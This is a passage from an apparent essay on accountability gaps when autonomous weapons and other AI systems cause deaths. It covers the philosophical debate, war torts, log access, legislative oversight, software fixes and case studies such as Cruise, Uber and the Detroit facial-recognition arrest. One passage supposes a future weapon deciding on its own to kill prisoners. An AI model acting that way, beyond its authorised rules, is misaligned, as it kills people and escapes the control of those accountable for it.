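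Königs doesn't rule gaps out, but he thinks their defenders have not explained when they occur. He imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle by herself and sends it out without trying to identify its risks. It injures bystanders. The vehicle's autonomy does not excuse her, and it would not excuse her if she had known the risk was high or had wanted to hurt someone. That leaves only cases in which people acted with due care. He thinks no one has clearly explained what conduct in those cases would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine had caused the harm but blameless because the machine was autonomous.

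Königs uses this against the deterrence version of the argument. Careless and malicious people can still be blamed, sued for compensation and punished, he argues, so a gap would remove no useful incentive. This is persuasive about the penalties that people may justly face, which is all he means to discuss. In practice, international courts have generally excused officers' careless mistakes about targets, so war-crimes law largely lacks the incentive he relies on, whether or not machines are involved.

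Königs is also unconvinced by Sparrow's claim that killing without anyone responsible treats the dead like vermin. He argues that an army can distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm whether or not anyone is responsible for the results. It can also show respect in other ways, such as monuments or a minute's silence, and he thinks saving even one life would matter more than sending a respectful message. A monument doesn't tell a family who decided to bomb their house. But Königs is right that insisting on an answer could mean more deaths. If a machine would spare people whom soldiers would have killed, it is hard to justify refusing it out of respect for victims. The answerability version of the argument therefore gives a reason against using such machines, but other reasons can outweigh it.

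Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, assigns the missing responsibility to commanders. His example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. On a form that asked about his interests, Green wrote that he had none "other than killing Iraqis". The Army left him on duty. He and three other soldiers later slipped away from a checkpoint to rape a 14-year-old girl, Abeer Qassim Hamzah al-Janabi. Green killed her parents and six-year-old sister, and Abeer was also murdered. Schieman argues that Green's leaders were to blame for keeping a man in combat who could not be trusted to kill only lawful targets. He says officers likewise share the blame for what their weapons do and must know the weapons' limits.

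The comparison works best when there have been warnings. It also shows that without Green, the murderer, the only wrong left would be his leaders' negligence, which seems much too small in proportion to the deaths.

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), argues that even if designers deserve some blame for a robot's behaviour, it may be too little to match the harm, and a large team would share it. He calls this problem attenuation. Compensation is easier to arrange than punishment, because the law can make someone pay without proof of fault, or a public fund can pay. Danaher cites experiments in which people punished according to how much an offender deserved it, even when they said they favoured deterrence. He predicts that as robots cause more harm, people will look for someone who deserves to suffer for it and find nobody. They may then punish scapegoats, or lose faith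 in the law and take revenge themselves.

Danaher does not regard this as an objection to using robots. He points out that a strict retributivist, who thinks people should be punished only because they deserve it, has no complaint about a robot that kills when no human is at fault: "Nobody who deserves punishment is going unpunished." In the invented campaign above, the soldiers behind 15 deliberate killings escaped the punishment they deserved, whereas nobody did in the machine case. Anyone who values accountability purely as retribution should therefore find the human record worse than the machine gap, which reverses the usual comparison.

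His prediction about public anger may not hold in war, which he expressly leaves aside. The people who want punishment are usually on the opposite side from those who could impose it. When Israel arrested reservists over the abuse at Sde Teiman, the anger that followed was largely at the arrests. Scapegoating seems more likely. Bo cites aviation research showing that people continued to blame pilots for accidents as automated systems took over more of the flying. Armies could likewise blame the most junior person near the machine.

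### Which soldiers the machines would replace

The human record averages across different kinds of military work, but armies will not replace soldiers in all of them at once. Many of the best-documented crimes took place at close quarters, in houses and prisons. Heller expects machines to match soldiers sooner in the air and at sea than in dense cities, where it may take decades or never happen. Armies now punish almost nobody for deaths from the air, as in the strike files that Azmat Khan obtained. If Heller is right about the order, machines would first take over work that already carries little accountability, and the average overstates how much accountability would be lost.

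Supporters of the deterrence version can reply that even a few punishments may restrain many soldiers, so losing those few could have a disproportionate effect. But replacing a soldier with a machine removes both the threat of punishment and the person it was meant to restrain, so lost deterrence matters only for the people who remain.

The infantry would still face the same courts as before, but the commander who sends the machine might escape them if a deliberate attack on civilians can pass for a malfunction. Heller expects the machine's records to expose such an officer. Those records would belong to the officer's own armed force, however, and American commands could not even produce complete lists of war-crimes allegations. The deterrence argument therefore still holds in a narrower form, limited to commanders who could hide deliberate attacks.

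### Crimes a machine would not commit

The threat of punishment is best suited to deterring planned crimes, and soldiers commit many of these for reasons that machines don't have. A court in Kentucky sentenced Green to life in prison for the al-Janabi killings, but nobody would prefer the murders and the sentence to no murders. A machine at the same checkpoint would have had no wish to leave it. Some soldiers also commit crimes to avenge a friend, which a machine would not do. If there are fewer punishments because there are fewer such crimes, neither version of the argument gives us a reason to regret it.

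The deterrence version of the argument is strongest for massacres that leaders order. The killings at Srebrenica needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might have refused or later given evidence, as some marines did after Haditha. Machines would carry out a criminal order, and their data would become evidence only if somebody preserved it and handed it over. A leader could therefore find mass killing easier and safer to order. However, trials are least likely to deter leaders who see atrocities as the way to win.

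Sparrow's original example fits neither category, because the aircraft in it kills surrendering soldiers on purpose and without orders. Heller denies that a machine decides anything. In his view it carries out the targeting rules people gave it, so an unexpected killing is an accident. If a future machine chose to kill prisoners for reasons of its own, Heller's comparison with human mistakes would fail. A pilot who made the same choice would be a war criminal, and the answerability version would apply in full.

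### Which gap can reform narrow?

Bo's hope for reform raises the possibility that the two gaps differ in kind, and that better laws and courts could narrow only the human one. To narrow it, states could make reckless attacks on civilians a crime everywhere, move investigations out of the accused's chain of command, and keep the records they have so often lost. Nobody has yet shown that such changes achieve much. Britain replaced investigators who were not independent enough, but still prosecuted nobody over the claims from Iraq.

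For machines, Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem suggests that reforms such as auditing stop helping past a certain level of autonomy. But a government can choose how much autonomy to allow. Bo also suggests that criminal courts could punish people who fail to supervise a system, and could ask whether they should have foreseen the risk instead of whether they intended the harm. She concedes that if nobody can tell why a system acted as it did, it may be impossible to prove what caused the deaths.

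Governments could also announce in advance that a particular person will answer for whatever a machine does. Danaher considers such a rule for company managers and warns that it could punish people who don't deserve it and discourage useful inventions. *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* examines whether people could take responsibility for AI-caused harm simply by saying that they do. A minister who did so would give bereaved families someone to question, but would not become guilty of anything by saying it.

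No reform can find a guilty person if everyone took proper care, whether a soldier or a machine fired. But replacing soldiers with machines could leave nobody at fault for deaths that would previously have been somebody's fault, even if no court ever said so. A gunner who fires without checking the map is at fault, and a law against recklessness could convict him. If a machine took over his work, it might misidentify one car in a thousand, even though its makers had tested it properly. Its commander might have accepted that error rate because gunners did worse. When the machine destroys a family's car, perhaps nobody has been careless.

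This is the best remaining case for the answerability version, because even better courts would have no one to hold answerable. Fewer families also die in this case. But if the tests were poor or the error rate was plainly too high, the people who approved the machine are at fault instead of the gunner, and a court could pursue them if the law had specified beforehand what they had to check.

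## What accountability for AI systems would have to reproduce

When a court-martial tries a soldier for murder, a single proceeding can deter other soldiers, condemn the killing and establish in public what happened. An AI system that contributes to a death can't stand trial, so different people and procedures would have to do each job. Some of these jobs may be easier with a machine than with a soldier.

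### Who can respond to a threat

The people who build, buy and use an AI system can all respond to the threat of a sanction. They also make most of their decisions weeks or years before anyone is hurt, with time to consider the consequences, so they should be easier to deter than a frightened soldier at a checkpoint.

The same delay makes it hard to convict them of the killing itself. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) points out that a commander who authorises a system today can deny knowing what it will do later. It cites the appeal of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, in which judges at the Yugoslav tribunal held that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". By that standard, an officer who knew what a weapon was capable of would still not be guilty, although the ICC's "should have known" test is broader.

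A law could avoid this difficulty by penalising a bad decision about the system, whether or not anyone can prove guilt for a death.

| Who | What a law could penalise | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Hiding a known fault; skipping or falsifying tests | Military secrecy; the customer approved the design |
| Buyer | Accepting a system without the required tests or legal review | The defence ministry would be investigating itself |
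| Commander | Exceeding the system's approved limits; using it again after a known failure | Superiors may have demanded the pace |
| State | Any unlawful harm the system causes | The state has to accept liability |

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, contains limits that would make charges against commanders easier to prove. Under the draft, states should restrict an autonomous weapon's types of target, its area and duration of operation, and the number of attacks it can carry out. Suppose a weapon's orders allow it to operate for two hours and its commander leaves it running for six. A prosecutor could prove the breach from the running time, without showing what the commander expected to happen. The penalty would be modest, but if research on ordinary crime applies here, a modest penalty that follows most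 breaches may deter more than a murder charge that almost always fails.

Developers are harder to hold accountable, at least in the United States. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had disclosed any danger that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives contractors a reason to report dangers but not to look for them, since they don't have to disclose dangers they never discover. The law would therefore also have to require them to test.

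### War torts

Victims can be compensated even when no individual is guilty. In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Crootof (2016) imagines an autonomous vessel that patrols for enemy warships and torpedoes a cruise ship. If nobody intended this or acted recklessly, nobody has committed a war crime, but Crootof wants the state to pay anyway. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, and her "war torts" are serious violations of the laws of war for which a state is responsible even if no individual is guilty. She models them on the accident law that courts developed when industrial machines began to injure people whom nobody had meant to harm. She prefers this to a ban because she thinks autonomous weapons are too useful to give up and may prove more humane than soldiers.

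The passengers' families would need to show that the state's vessel sank the ship and that the attack was unlawful, but not what any officer knew. The state couldn't escape responsibility by blaming the machine because, as Malik and colleagues explain, international law treats the conduct of a state's armed forces as the state's conduct, whoever or whatever carried it out.

States have occasionally paid on similar terms. In 1996 the United States settled a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice over Iran Air Flight 655. It agreed to pay $300,000 for each Iranian victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not, but did not admit liability. A settlement like this compensates families for part of their loss without any finding that someone did wrong.

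The biggest weakness of war torts is that states must consent to them. The countries that most want autonomous weapons would have to agree to pay for the harm those weapons cause. Crootof asks who would have been accountable if an autonomous system had shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile destroyed over Ukraine in 2014 with 298 people on board. In 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the attack, but Russia had already left the court's system and treated the ruling as void. Crootof also observes that governments show little interest in international liability. She cites a 2008 survey of more than a dozen treaties on cross-border environmental damage, few of which had come into force.

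Even a state that consented might not change its behaviour. After the attack on the Kunduz hospital, the United States offered families about $6,000 for each person killed. For 42 deaths that comes to roughly $250,000, which is too little to matter to an air force's budget. Larger sums can also fail to deter. American cities have repeatedly paid claims against the same police officers out of general funds. A war tort would have a better chance of deterring if the money came from the budget of the force that used the weapon.

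A state could also argue that if no precaution would have prevented an accident, the accident broke no law and so was not a war tort. Crootof mentions an older and broader proposal by the lawyer Michael Reisman, under which states would compensate civilians for unintended injuries whether or not anyone had violated the laws of war. That would spare families a difficult legal argument, but governments would have to pay for injuries from lawful attacks as well, so they are even less likely to agree to it.

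### Logs, and who may read them

Soldiers forget things and can agree on a false story, but a machine can record what its sensors detected, how it classified each object, which version of its software was running and who gave it instructions. With a complete record, investigators can replay an attack by feeding the same data to the same software, which they can't do with the marines' decisions at Haditha. They can also change one input at a time to look for causes. If the software attacks a house that an old database lists as a barracks, but doesn't attack when investigators delete the entry, then the entry was a cause of the attack.

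In practice the record may be incomplete. An attack drone that explodes on its target destroys its own memory, so it has to transmit the data first, and enemy jamming may prevent that. Software that learns in the field may have changed by the time investigators copy it. Replaying the software can't show whether an officer read a warning, so someone also has to preserve the staff's messages and approvals.

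Good records achieve little if only the organisation under suspicion can see them. In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had video of all this, but California's vehicle regulator said the company showed it only the part up to the first stop. The regulator said it learned about the dragging from another agency. It had the power to take the cars off the road, and it suspended Cruise's permits. The company later admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.

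Armed forces seldom face a regulator like that. Outsiders may have to sue for evidence, as they did for the video of the Kabul drone strike. The draft by the GGE on LAWS calls for "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents, but does not require anyone to keep logs or show them to outsiders. Some governments want to rule out any obligation to share source code or training data. On 4 September 2026, when the group finished its work, Turkey's delegate said that nothing in the final report should be read as requiring states to share either, according to a United Nations transcript.

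A state could make its logs hard to falsify without revealing its secrets. After each mission, its forces could send an outside body a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the log. The code reveals nothing about the log's contents, but it no longer matches if anyone alters the log. After a disputed attack, an inspector with security clearance could check the log against the code. The state might still refuse to produce the log, but it could not deny that the log existed.

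### Telling a legislature

Malik and colleagues suggest that outside review could come from the parliamentary and congressional bodies that oversee intelligence and defence, which can already see classified material. Their proposal covers cyber weapons that can attack without human approval of each target and could affect civilian infrastructure. A government would have to notify its oversight body within 72 hours of authorising one. In the notice, the government would confirm that it had identified the responsible commander and assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate, and would describe the targets and foreseeable side effects. The oversight body could privately question the officials who had reviewed the decision, and would publish a redacted finding.

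The notice would later serve as a dated record of what officials expected. If it listed hospital computers among the foreseeable side effects, a minister could hardly claim that the computers' failure was unforeseeable. A similar notice for autonomous weapons could be compared with the logs after an attack, though Malik and colleagues do not extend their proposal to such weapons.

Few countries could adopt it quickly. Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and found that at most one of them could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that let these bodies see secret material often exclude particular ongoing operations.

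It's also uncertain whether legislators would use the power well. Malik and colleagues expect officials to find it easier to write a misleading notice than to keep up a false story under questioning, but they know of no direct test of this. They also acknowledge research suggesting that politicians prefer to wait for complaints rather than carry out costly inspections. American law already requires the defence secretary to inform congressional committees within 48 hours of sensitive military cyber operations. Senators who wanted the Minab report have found that they can do little when a department withholds a document.

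Software can also do its damage in less than seventy-two hours. In 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program that American prosecutors attribute to Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine around the world within hours and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. A notice sent on the third day could have helped establish responsibility, but not stop the program.

### One fault in every copy

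An engineer who finds a fault in software can remove it from every copy, whereas punishing one soldier may not change what others do. After the accident in San Francisco, Cruise updated the software in all 950 of its driverless cars.

Until someone fixes the fault, however, every copy can repeat it. In October 2018, a flight-control program on a Boeing 737 MAX responded to a false sensor reading by pushing the nose down, and the plane crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. American regulators estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but they let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Less than five months later, the same program contributed to a crash in Ethiopia that killed 157 people. Governments grounded the fleet only after this second crash.

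To compare the value of correction with that of punishment, suppose that the campaign in our invented example, in which soldiers wrongly kill 100 people, 20 deliberately and 80 by mistake, happens every year. The army punishes someone for five of the deliberate killings, or 25%, and a reform doubles that to 50%. In the median study that Entorf cites, a 10% rise in the probability of punishment goes with about 7% less crime. If soldiers responded as strongly, and the pattern held for so large a change, deliberate killings would fall by 38%, saving about eight lives a year. This estimate is probably too high, because threats seem to have less effect on violence than on offences such as fraud.

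Machines doing the same work would kill 60 people a year, all by mistake. Suppose that half of those people die because the software misidentifies lorries carrying pipes as rocket launchers, and that a fix prevents 90% of these deaths.

| Reform (all deaths invented) | Deaths a year before | Deaths a year after | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the punishment rate for deliberate killings by soldiers | 100 | 92 | 8 |
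| Find and repair the machines' recurring fault | 60 | 33 | 27 |
| Search for the fault with a 20% chance of finding it | 60 | 55 on average | 5 on average |
| Prevent 28% of soldiers' mistakes through better training | 100 | 78 | 22 |

The repair saves more than three times as many lives as the extra punishment. But an army has to find the fault first, and on these numbers searching for it saves more lives than punishment only if the chance of success is above about 29%. Letting outsiders study the logs could raise that chance. The repair must also work. If the update introduced a new fault that killed five people a month, that fault would kill more people in six months than the repair saves in a year.

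The last row uses the estimated fall in force after the Louisville police were trained to calm confrontations. Nobody knows whether soldiers' mistakes would fall as much, but an army can benefit from correction without using machines. It can also correct errors in the target database its human analysts use.

Punishment can keep faults from being corrected if it frightens people into hiding them. To avoid this, American aviation has pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an accidental violation that a pilot reports promptly, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An army could likewise protect an analyst who reports that software misidentifies lorries, and still punish an officer who suppresses the report.

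### Machines that refuse

Soldiers sometimes prevent a crime by refusing to take part, but refusal can be dangerous. Dražen Erdemović, who helped shoot prisoners from Srebrenica, said that when he objected, his commander told him to go and stand with the victims.

A machine could refuse an order without fear if its makers had programmed it to. For instance, software could compare a target's coordinates with a list of protected hospitals and block the attack if they matched, a check that nobody made at Kunduz. In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" that would stop a weapon from carrying out attacks that broke the laws of war. Such a governor might prevent many mistakes, but it is a weaker safeguard against a government that wants a massacre, because the government could order engineers to remove it.

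The laws of war permit soldiers to kill enemy fighters but do not oblige them to. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, wrote that he once chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along holding up his trousers, though shooting him would have been legal. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue that this freedom to hold back is fundamental to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in war, and that autonomous weapons would apply force to the full extent the law allows. Their objection therefore applies even to a machine that obeys the law better than soldiers do. They find some legal support in the general principles of the laws of war for requiring human control, and more in human rights law.

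An army could program some restraint, such as an order never to fire on people who are running away. That would spare categories of people chosen in advance, but not the man whose trousers were falling down. It is hard to say how much mercy would be lost, because nobody records the enemies whom soldiers decide not to shoot. Accountability can't replace this kind of mercy, since a soldier who fires lawfully has nothing to answer for.

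### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was closest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the startled pilots to fly a plane they had mostly been monitoring.

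A death in Tempe, Arizona, fits the idea in part. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for automated driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also criticised Uber for poor safety procedures and for failing to guard against drivers' tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

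Vasquez was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had created a job that people are known to do badly. If courts punish only the driver, a company has less reason to redesign the job.

Rules that require a human to approve each attack could produce more crumple zones. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign against autonomous weapons, told UN delegates in March that accountability is possible only with "meaningful human control". An Israeli analyst with 20 seconds to check each name had formal control but little means of using it. Before blaming an operator, investigators should establish whether that person had the time and information to catch the error and the authority to stop the attack. If not, they should look for whoever designed the procedure.

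### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. State police ran an image from the security video through facial-recognition software, which listed possible matches, including an old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams. Detectives then showed six photos to a security contractor, who had watched the video but not witnessed the theft, and she picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

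The contractor's choice added almost nothing to the software's match. The program looks for people who resemble the thief, so anyone who compares its match with the video will probably see a resemblance. More accurate software might make this worse by finding closer lookalikes.

Suspects can't challenge a facial-recognition match if they don't know that software picked them out. Williams held the image from the video beside his face and told the detectives that it wasn't him. He learned that software had identified him when one of them remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a defendant details of the facial-recognition system used to identify him.

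Prosecutors dropped the case against Williams within two weeks, but he had to sue for a remedy and didn't get one until June 2024. Detroit paid him $300,000. It also agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people solely because of a facial-recognition match, or because a witness chose them from a line-up that followed directly from such a match. The police had to review earlier cases in which they had used the software to get arrest warrants. As with court-supervised reform of a whole department, a federal judge can enforce the agreement, in this case for four years.

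The settlement compensated Williams and corrected the procedure that had failed him, and nobody had to prove a crime. It came too late to help Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in February 2023, three years after Williams's arrest. Her arrest also followed a facial-recognition match and a photo line-up. The new rules are also limited to Detroit, whereas a software company can send a fix to every customer.

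### What the UN decision settles

People misidentified by an autonomous weapon have no equivalent of Williams's lawsuit, and the UN talks have not produced one. The group of experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the group's chair confirms that the report includes measures on responsibility and accountability. Austria's delegate complains that a few countries got important paragraphs removed at the last minute.

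The November conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and Stanciuc reported it as a postponement. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) was more positive, reporting that governments had agreed to start developing rules and had given experts two years to draft a text. The two accounts are compatible, because experts will write rules but governments haven't decided whether those rules will bind anyone.

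Governments have agreed on little about accountability beyond the principle, accepted years earlier, that it cannot be transferred to machines. The December 2025 draft added that states must ensure individual accountability for the use of these weapons, but did not identify who should be held accountable for harm that occurs even though everyone took proper care. Turkey joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and that "must" referred only to duties each state already had. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of human control. Governments have not yet agreed on compensation for victims or outside access to records.

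Even the definition of the weapons could complicate an investigation. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines the September wording, which covers weapons and other components "operating together" that can find and kill a target without a human operator intervening. A system like Lavender, whose recommendations a person approves, would probably fall outside it, however brief the approval. The wording may also be too broad. An earlier draft covered only components functionally integrated with the weapon, such as a launcher. In a modern network, one sensor may find the target, a second confirm it, and a distant computer choose which weapon fires. These roles can change from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance whose records an investigator would need.
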